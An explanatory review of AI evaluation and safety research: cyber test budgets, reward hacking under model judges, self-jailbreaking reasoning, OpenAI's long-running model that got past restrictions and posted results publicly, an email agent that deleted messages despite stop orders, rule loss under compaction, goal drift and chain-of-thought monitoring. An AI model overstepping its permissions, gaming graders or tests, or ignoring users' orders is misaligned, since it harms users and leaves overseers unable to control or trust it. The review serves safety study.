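The April figure comes from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The Last Ones is a range with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. When AISI published its post on computing budgets, it had seen no model complete the range with a budget below 30 million tokens, so no model would have completed it in a test capped at 10 million.

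Zero Energy is harder than The Last Ones. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no way in planted by its designers. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months preparing the range and had expected it to challenge models for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so with a five-hour limit the model would have scored zero out of 12.

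These figures overstate how easily the public versions could attack a real company, partly because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start.

### Whether a model can cross a danger threshold unnoticed

Some companies tie their precautions to specific levels of ability. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out this level for its upcoming Astra model. In November, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, and AISI said its Zero Energy results supported that rating for both Astra models.

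The case for larger test budgets is that a model could reach such a level without the tests showing it:

1. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.
2. Some people who use the model will be able to spend more than the testers did.
3. Companies and governments decide which precautions to take by comparing test results with a threshold.
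4. A model can therefore be past the threshold while its test result is below it.

AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. In two real cases, The Last Ones and Zero Energy, a shorter test would have missed the ability completely.

A capped score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model didn't cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some high scores may overstate models' abilities. Testers have to read the records of successful runs before relying on the scores.

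The argument for testing with larger budgets is much weaker where scores level off early. On HealthBench, testers would have learned almost nothing new from a larger budget. But they can only discover that a score levels off by testing beyond that point at least once, and the result may hold only for the scaffold they used. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for all their tests and regard their results as a conservative estimate of what extra computing can do.

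Cost matters for both testers and attackers. In AISI's March study, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of the 71 security challenges would cost about $3,550 per model. Twelve runs on Zero Energy at the median price would cost about $2,000. A government, a company or a well-organized criminal group could afford either sum. But longer tasks could become expensive to test. In an experiment by the research group Epoch AI, one model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild an existing program from scratch.

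An attacker cares about the cost of each success, which Irregular calculates by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $80 and three in ten succeed, a success costs about $267. This cost is high when the budget is too small for any attempt to work. It falls as more attempts succeed, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly go into attempts that will fail anyway. A model may therefore have a dangerous ability that few people can afford to use, although falling prices make that less reassuring over time.

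A test that counts the best of many answers, and gives the model feedback on whether each is right, may measure a level of performance that no user could get. Someone who asks a medical question usually can't tell which of twelve answers is correct. In an attack on a computer network, however, one success is enough, and the attacker can see that it worked. The same is roughly true of programs with good tests and of proofs that software can check. This scoring is therefore realistic in cybersecurity and much less so in medicine or open-ended research.

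The argument is convincing for cybersecurity, where scores keep rising with the computing budget, long runs are affordable and models get real feedback. For other dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, these studies provide little evidence either way. The closest benchmark, HealthBench, mostly tests what a model knows and how well it replies.

### What developers report

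Readers often can't tell whether a published score is close to the best the model can do. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources that report or define tests on their seven benchmarks, including developers' announcements, technical documents and public leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no cost limit. Just over half did not state how many attempts a model made at each task.

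Reporting of token limits can vary even within one document. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, it stated a limit of one million tokens per task for TerminalBench but gave none for SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI gave no limit for either benchmark when it released GPT-5.4.

The survey ended in spring 2026, and AISI has since written that leading developers are improving how they test and report. The institute now tests the most capable models at several budgets and reports how reach and reliability change with the budget. It is also trying to find the smallest budget at which a model's reach stops growing. Another aim is to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, though it is still unclear whether such predictions work.

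Stating the token limit would help, but it would not be enough to make scores comparable. On Humanity's Last Exam, with the same limit of 5 million tokens, repeated attempts raised the score by 16 points more when the model received feedback on whether its answers were right than when it did not.

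## When revising its own work changes what a model aims at

Feedback on whether an answer is right has to come from a source outside the model that has the correct answer. Essays, reports and legal reviews have no answer key, so developers often have a second copy of the model grade the first copy's work. The model then gets better at whatever the grader rewards, which may not be what the user wants.

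### An essay that only its grader liked

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a model, the author, rewrote each essay five times. Another copy, the judge, graded every version from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. Both had the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. The loop resembled Self-Refine, with grades added.

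Separately, 23 people with humanities degrees or teaching jobs graded the essays using the same rubric. Three people read each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same series of rewrites. Their grades did not affect the editing. The researchers were looking for reward hacking, raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human graders gave the original essays similar grades. The judge's grades rose over the rounds and stayed high, while the human grades fell in the last round. Both sets of grades kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other parts of the rubric, the human grades stopped improving after one round or got worse toward the end.

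When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 graded each version without seeing the editing conversation, its grades stayed close to the human ones, so the model was not simply a generous grader. Pan and colleagues then varied whether the author and the judge could see one earlier round or three, which gave four combinations and 92 editing runs per model. The judge's grades clearly differed from the human ones when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When the two roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that a shared history makes both roles misread the rubric in the same way.

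GPT-4 did better. Its judge scored too high in the middle rounds, but the human grades were rising by the end. Both models are long out of date, and the experiment covered only one kind of writing.

### How a score steers the work without any training

The experiment didn't change the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The grades and comments stayed in the context, and the author wrote each new draft in response to them. If $R$ is the true quality of a draft and $e$ is the judge's error, the grade is $R+e$. The author can raise the grade by improving the essay or by adding something the judge overrates. Once the author has made the easy improvements, more of the gains come from $e$. This would explain why human grades often stopped rising after one round.

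Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes the clearest sign of the problem with two inequalities:

$$\hat J_{t+1}>\hat J_t,\qquad J_{t+1}<J_t$$

Here $\hat J_t$ is the average grade after round $t$, and $J_t$ is the average true quality. Grading errors cause trouble when they favor some drafts over others. If a judge gives every draft one point too many, it still ranks them correctly, so the error is harmless.

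The same thing can happen when developers train a model on a grader's scores, pick the highest-scoring of many outputs, or keep rewriting a stored prompt. Unlike a bad revision to a single essay, a bad instruction in a stored prompt affects every later task that uses that prompt.

### Newer models and misleading feedback

Wrong feedback still misleads much stronger models. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two of the visible tests, making both wrong. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. The table shows the percentage of correct programs, as measured by separate hidden tests.

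| Model | First program | After one revision | After eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4 | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9 | 60.5 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2 | 25.5 | 25.0 |

A correct program failed only the two wrong tests, so a model that had written one kept seeing a wrong test until it broke its program. GPT-5 often alternated between changing its program to satisfy a wrong test and undoing the change when a correct test failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it improved from round to round when all the tests were correct.

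One problem was to write a program that checks whether a number is prime. After wrong feedback, a model added a special rule that 0 is prime. Such crude fixes were fairly rare in most models. More often, the model concluded that it had misunderstood the problem and solved a different one. Trusting a failed test is usually sensible, so these results show too much trust in feedback rather than an attempt to cheat. But the problem statement was still in the context, and it contradicted the tests.

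Reinforcement learning on revising programs raised the number of harmful changes of this kind in Qwen3 8B from 229 to 855. Part of the increase may reflect better programming, because a change counted only if the new program also passed the correct visible tests. When Chen and colleagues added training examples with wrong tests, the number fell to 85. That model's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions despite the wrong tests. On a separate benchmark with correct tests, it scored about half a point lower than the model trained without those examples.

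Grading by another model also causes problems in commercial use. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), Wahi describes months of running systems in which 2026 models rewrote prompts for contract review and code assessment. One new prompt copied the judge model's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

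In another case, the model deleted the grading instructions it was supposed to improve. The grader's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the software adopted the empty instructions.

Wahi's current system uses simple mechanical checks to make the final decision. A new prompt takes effect only if it passes both those checks and a model's review, and it stays only if the measured success rate does not fall. The tests include a few cases that no system can pass without cheating, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The evidence is one engineer's account of systems they built, and some test sets had as few as nine cases.

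Neither Chen nor Wahi repeated the essay experiment, so the best current models may be much better at editing essays. In the programming test, GPT-5 lost far less accuracy than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that the problem is much worse in some models than in others.

### Reasoning that erodes refusals

A model can also mislead itself without a judge or a test. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models that developers had first trained to refuse harmful requests and then trained further on mathematics, science or programming. Before the further training, which contained nothing harmful, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 requests in a standard safety test. Afterward, they gave harmful answers to between 60 and 95%, depending on the model.

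In their chains of thought, the models often excused harmful requests by assuming they were for research, fiction or a security test, though the user had given no such reason. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after "jailbreaking", the term for tricking a model into breaking its rules. It accounted for 20 to 60% of the harmful answers.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of these cases, their reasoning described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95 to 99% of the time.

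To see what the excuses did, Yong and Bach identified patterns in one model's internal activity that track how willing it is to comply and how harmful it judges a request to be. In 102 cases, they compared the excuse with a newly generated sentence that made no excuse. The excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the replacement hardly changed either. Strengthening the harmfulness pattern after an excuse made the model refuse again in many cases.

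But the model was already more inclined to comply before it began reasoning. The mathematics and science training had therefore weakened its refusals directly, and the excuses weakened them further.

A small change to the training prevented most of the harm. Yong and Bach retrained the same model on its original 1,000 science and mathematics examples plus 50 in which the reasoning weighs a request against safety rules. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did as well as before on reasoning tests. In about 37% of its safe responses, the reasoning still contained an excuse, but the model refused anyway. The study used only open models with at most 32 billion parameters and limited them to 500 tokens of reasoning in the safety test.

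### Reasoning that strengthens refusals

Reasoning can also make a model follow its rules better. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1, its first reasoning model, to think about safety rules before answering:

1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gave the model requests together with the relevant safety rules, and collected responses whose reasoning referred to those rules.
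3. It removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on what remained, so that the model learned to recall the rules by itself.
4. It used reinforcement learning, in which another model that could see the rules scored the answers.

Earlier methods used written rules to decide which answers to reward but did not show the model the rules, so it had to infer them from examples. Self-Refine lets a model criticize a draft but does not teach it any rules to check the draft against.

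o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. A model that simply refused more often would improve only at the first. In one example, o1 decoded a harmful request that a user had hidden in a simple cipher, recalled the rule that applied and refused. OpenAI also found that the safety training carried over to kinds of requests it had not covered. These are OpenAI's results for its own model, and o1 differed from the other three in more than its safety training.

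Training smaller models on this reasoning works less well. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning written by seven stronger ones. Using a larger teacher model did not always make the small model safer. The small models learned to reason about the rules but kept some of their old unsafe behavior, even after reinforcement learning.

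The failures were also inconsistent. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer drew safe ones more than half the time. When the model answered unsafely, its internal activity tended to be closer to that of the original model, before safety training. Choosing the answer least like the original model cut successful attacks by about 28 to 35% on three tests, but it also lowered scores by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge.

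### What decides which effect wins

The clearest evidence comes from Yong and Bach's retrained model. It had the same starting point and the same mathematics and science examples as the unsafe version, and it also reasoned before answering. It was safer because of 50 added examples, which taught it to use its reasoning to apply a rule. The other training had rewarded only solving the problem, and a model trained only that way may treat a rule as one more obstacle to work around.

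OpenAI's first step, which also left out safety data, resembles the training that weakened refusals in the open models. The later steps added what those models lacked. Chen and colleagues' programming results fit the same explanation, since training that rewarded revision made models accept feedback too readily, and examples of wrong feedback largely corrected this.

Pathmanathan and Huang found that the starting model also matters. Yong and Bach tested single requests that were plainly harmful, and 50 examples may not be enough for a larger model, or for an agent whose work raises no obvious safety question until hours into a task.

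### Consistent and erratic errors

Reward hacking and eroded refusals both matter more if a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent models' errors are, using a standard formula from statistics:

$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. One model always outputs 14, and another outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 16, but the first model's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

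The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models at least 30 times on most tasks, which included science questions, software repairs and questions about safety-related attitudes. The erratic share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions call for longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were more erratic.

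Making models larger had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat more erratic errors on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a step-by-step method for finding the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger versions reduced bias much faster than variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

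Telling a model to reason for longer slightly reduced the erratic share in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The large increases came when a model happened to write more than usual on the same question. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that an attempt is going badly. The same may be true in the tests where longer answers were less accurate.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They think this makes reward hacking and badly chosen training goals relatively more important.

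### Objections to the study

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), RobertM points out that the share of errors that are erratic doesn't measure how many errors there are. A model that is almost never wrong could still have a high share. RobertM also objects that the study largely ignores models that deceive their developers. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's researchers, replied that the question is what the remaining failures look like as models improve, and that a deceptive model's failures would show up as bias. But they would show up only if the test gave the model a reason to deceive, since a model with a hidden goal could answer science questions honestly and show no bias.

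The measure also doesn't distinguish inability from bad intent. For a software test that a model passes with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the erratic share is $p$. A test the model never passes therefore counts as a perfectly consistent error, even if the model just lacks the skill.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that paper's main result. A short argument may support only one or two answers to a question, while a long one can make several look plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, not because of anything about the models. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

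In the discussion of RobertM's critique, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. The team then revised its text. The link between length and erratic errors remains, but it is weak evidence about how a much more capable model with its own goals would behave.

### Different precautions for each kind of failure

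Running a model several times helps with erratic errors but does little for consistent ones, because averaging $E$ independent answers divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging eight answers cuts the error from 5 to 1.5 if squared bias is 1 and variance is 4, but only to about 4.1 if those values are swapped.

Consistent errors have to be fixed at their source, by changing the feedback, the training or the goal. The essay judge needed a grader that had not taken part in the conversation, because another judge with the same history would probably have made the same mistake. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks on which they thought the training goal was sound, so their results provide little evidence about how often flawed feedback causes this kind of error. Consistent errors are at least easy to reproduce once someone has found the situation that triggers them.

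An erratic failure may not appear in testing. If a model does something destructive in one run out of 1,000, a test of 100 runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, but 1,000 runs in real use have a 63% chance of including at least one failure. Testers therefore need many runs. Agents also need backups and limits on irreversible actions, because averaging several attempts doesn't help if the first one has already deleted the files.

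Erratic refusals are a special case because the person asking can also try again. If a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, someone who asks eight times has a 57% chance of getting at least one. The developer can sample several answers and return the safest, but must also limit or detect repeated attempts.

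## OpenAI's pause of a long-running model, and instructions lost in long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture went beyond its permissions when the company began limited, monitored internal use. OpenAI paused access after seeing unwanted behavior that its existing tests had not captured. It later changed the model and the safeguards around it, then restored limited access.

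### Results posted to a public site

OpenAI describes two incidents. In one, the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to lower the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the small model. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's instructions and submitted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

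In the other incident, the model was working on a problem and noticed that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to recover these solutions from the system that evaluates submissions. In both incidents, the model got past technical restrictions meant to stop it.

OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Leaking a training trick did little harm, but OpenAI could not have taken back a leaked password or customer file either.

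The report does not explain why the model followed the contest's instructions instead of OpenAI's. The model may have lost track of the instruction to use Slack, or it may have remembered it and given the contest's rules priority. Better memory would fix only the first problem.

### Why the existing tests missed it

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. This one kept trying, and in the NanoGPT case it took an hour to get past the restriction. In a thirty-minute test, it would have appeared to stay within its limits, much as a test with a small token budget can miss an ability.

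Longer runs also give a model more chances to do something wrong. If each step independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action, a 50-step test would have a 0.5% chance of including at least one, while a 5,000-step run would have a 39% chance.

Another reason is that many safety controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and prompting the user about sensitive ones. But a series of steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. Opening a file, writing a short script and contacting a server are all routine for a coding agent, but together they could copy someone's private work. OpenAI concludes that a monitor also has to assess where the whole sequence is leading.

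OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. Short tests cannot reveal this because they end while the instructions are still only a few steps back.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that improving on those tests led to safer behavior in real use. It trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which kept the model aligned for longer. It also added a monitor that checks the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users can also inspect these long sessions more easily.

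To check the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one of these, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command timed out, so if OpenAI rated it low severity because nothing happened, the rating depended partly on luck.

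All the evidence comes from OpenAI, and the report gives very few figures. It omits how many runs went wrong, what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught, and how often they interrupted harmless work. The rerun was also an inexact comparison because the model did not always attempt the same thing the second time.

OpenAI also wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. That is reassuring only if the company finds such cases quickly. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company disclosed four more incidents in October. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. The incidents may have involved other models.

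The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomes the pause but does not accept monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution. In thezvi's view, gradual release works if the developer uses failures to find the underlying problem, but is dangerous if the developer only patches each failure as it appears. OpenAI did some of both by training the model to remember instructions, which addresses a cause, and using a monitor, which catches bad behavior whatever the cause. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced more monitoring, alignment and security work after a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

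### An email agent that stopped asking first

In February 2026, a much simpler agent lost an instruction from its user. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence group, had connected the agent to an email inbox. It ran on OpenClaw, open-source software for personal AI assistants. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, in the wording Willison quotes from Yue's posts, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails in bulk anyway. A screenshot shows Yue ordering it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

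Fortune (2026) reported that the setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary lost the original instruction. Fortune wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it reportedly tried to delete emails.

No outside party has confirmed the cause. Another user suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue replies that they had deleted every such instruction they could find, might have missed one, and had not figured that part out. Compaction does not explain why the agent did not follow three new orders to stop. It may not have read them until it finished what it was doing.

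Still, it is easy to see how a reasonable summary could cause this. Suppose an agent has gone through 300 of 460 emails when the scaffold compacts its context:

| In the context before | In the summary |
|---|---|
| A request to suggest which emails to delete | Task: clean up the inbox |
| An order not to delete anything until the user agrees | |
| The full text of 300 emails | 300 of 460 emails reviewed |
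| 140 suggested deletions, with reasons | 140 emails to delete, mostly newsletters and old notices |
| | Next: review the other 160 and finish the cleanup |

The summary has changed "suggest" to "clean up", so the agent no longer has any reason to wait. Yet nothing in the summary is plainly false, and it contains everything the agent needs to continue. If the user now writes "keep going", deleting the 140 emails looks like the obvious next step.

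In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident with gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. The scaffold compacted the context into a summary once it passed 100,000 tokens. The researchers made 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "keep going" or "continue". The agent never deleted anything before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions.

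The summaries kept the order to wait in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75. When the researchers repeated the order in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one of these it wrote its own approval, and in another it asked for confirmation and called the delete command at the same time. The rest of the summary still described a deletion job, which may have weakened the repeated order.

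### How often summaries lose rules

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compared how seven models responded to the same forbidden request with and without compaction. Each run began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long stretch of ordinary work and then a request that broke the rule. Each percentage below is based on 189 runs.

| What the model had in its context | Runs that broke the rule |
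|---|---|
| No rule at any point | 47% |
| The full history, including the rule | 0% |
| A summary of the history | 30% |
| The summary plus the exact wording of the rule | 0% |

In a closer check of 81 summaries, the models broke the rule 40% of the time when the summary dropped it and never when the summary kept it. Rule-breaking depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1, an open model, broke rules 7% of the time when working from its own summaries and 53% of the time with summaries by a DeepSeek model.

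After compaction, the models broke arbitrary company rules half the time, but violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, rose by only six percentage points. Models learn these general rules in training, so following them does not depend on the context. A safety test that covers only general rules would miss most of the problem. Chen kept the summaries very short, which made them more likely to omit rules. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%.

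Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules into conversations of about 100,000 tokens and found that the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of them on average. Whether a rule survived depended on how much text the summary had to cover. In one setup, the summary was about 530 tokens long for 10,000 tokens of text and about 630 for 100,000, so far more text had to fit into almost the same space. In the same setup, the summary kept 80% of rules from the latest user message, 57% from the middle of the conversation and 36% from the start, which is where users tend to give standing instructions.

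Stronger models on realistic tasks lose rules too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary omits a rule, later summaries have no source for it. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

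The loss of the rules was hardly visible in the agents' scores. For the two models with million-token windows, compacting more often made no measurable difference to task performance. An agent could reread its files to check its progress, but the rules existed only in its context. It is not clear that losing the rules caused cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

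Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, far more than in Wang's tests, which used smaller models and mostly artificial conversations. The summaries dropped only 6% of instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may write better summaries. Larger windows also make compaction less frequent.

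### Goals that drift without any summary

Models can stop following instructions that are still in their context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that as a conversation grew longer, models became less likely to obey rules about what not to do but kept following rules about what to do. One explanation is that a prohibition from turn 2 has to compete for attention with everything after it. Another is that each time a model follows a positive rule, it leaves an example for itself to copy, while obeying a prohibition leaves no such example. The study favors the first explanation but could not fully separate the two.

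Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it received. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimizing carbon emissions. The agent then received news articles and stakeholder emails that favored profit but never ordered it to change its goal. An agent that put 80% of its money into low-emission stocks without this pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2.

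With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A prompt that told the agent to ignore everything else greatly reduced drift, but it was less effective when the agent first had to pursue profit and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its original goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were more likely to leave old high-emission stocks unsold than to buy new ones.

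To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one repeated token, keeping the distance from the instructions the same. Most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless text, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests agents copy their own past behavior, as in self-conditioning, although most of the links were not statistically significant.

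These were models of 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored drift at each step $t$ from what the fund held:

$$GD_t=0.5-0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{right}}-B_{\text{wrong}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here $B_{\text{right}}$ and $B_{\text{wrong}}$ are the amounts in stocks that fit the goal and stocks that do not. A fund with 70% in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3.

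Under pressure alone, the newer models showed almost no drift in 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. In the harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. The others mostly recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but they failed to sell what the fund already held. Each result is based on ten runs, and a smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. The effect could still matter for companies that have a cheap model start a job and a stronger one finish it.

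Agents may also break a rule for a reason that sounds good. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), every model tested violated its system prompt more often when comments in the coding agent's environment appealed to a value such as security or privacy. Longer runs also increased violations, but less consistently.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest way to keep standing rules from being lost in compaction is to store them separately and add them back, word for word, after every summary. In Chen's tests this added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. The models still completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed, so the fix did not make them too cautious. Chen also found that when the scaffold left the system message out of compaction, a rule placed there survived, but the same rule in a user's message was lost and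 violations rose by 50 points.

Users rarely label their rules, so a system has to identify them before storing them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a list. The list kept more than 90% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, adding the list to the summary raised the share of answers that followed the rule from about 54%, not much better than guessing, to 93–96%. Rules that users only imply are harder to store this way.

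An agent may disobey a stored rule, as the 13 inbox sessions with a repeated order show. For irreversible actions, a developer can build the approval into the tool, so that the delete command does nothing until the user confirms. This would have protected Yue's inbox regardless of what the agent remembered. But OpenAI's model got past technical restrictions, so more persistent agents also need a monitor that follows the whole run. The monitor should take the user's original instructions from the stored record, because the agent's latest summary may omit them.

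## What written reasoning still shows overseers

A monitor that follows a whole run can read an agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. The reasoning matters because an agent may take the same action for different reasons. For example, it may copy a folder to make a backup or to get around a restriction. Monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing, therefore depends a good deal on what the model writes before it acts.

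### Why long plans should pass through text

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organizations explained why it might be hard for a model to do without written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) starts with the harms that worry them most, such as sabotage designed to go unnoticed. Such harms probably require planning, and a model making a long plan needs somewhere to keep intermediate results.

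A transformer can perform only a limited number of dependent reasoning steps outside the text, because its number of layers is fixed. Only a written token can carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom one, so a longer chain of steps must pass through the text at some point.

For this to help overseers, three things have to be true:

1. The task is too hard for the model to do without writing out steps.
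2. The text reflects the computation that leads to the action.
3. The model does not shape the text for whoever reads it.

Korbak and colleagues thought the models of 2025 mostly met these conditions but called the situation fragile. Reinforcement learning that rewards only results could let the reasoning drift from readable English. Developers might grade the reasoning itself, for example on whether it is short or inoffensive, and so teach models to write what graders like. New designs might let models reason without text.

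Models also tend to reason in text when they don't need to. Monitors have caught models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. But training could remove this tendency to reason in text.

The argument also doesn't cover harm that takes no planning. For example, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails did so because it was missing an instruction.

### Problems solved without written steps

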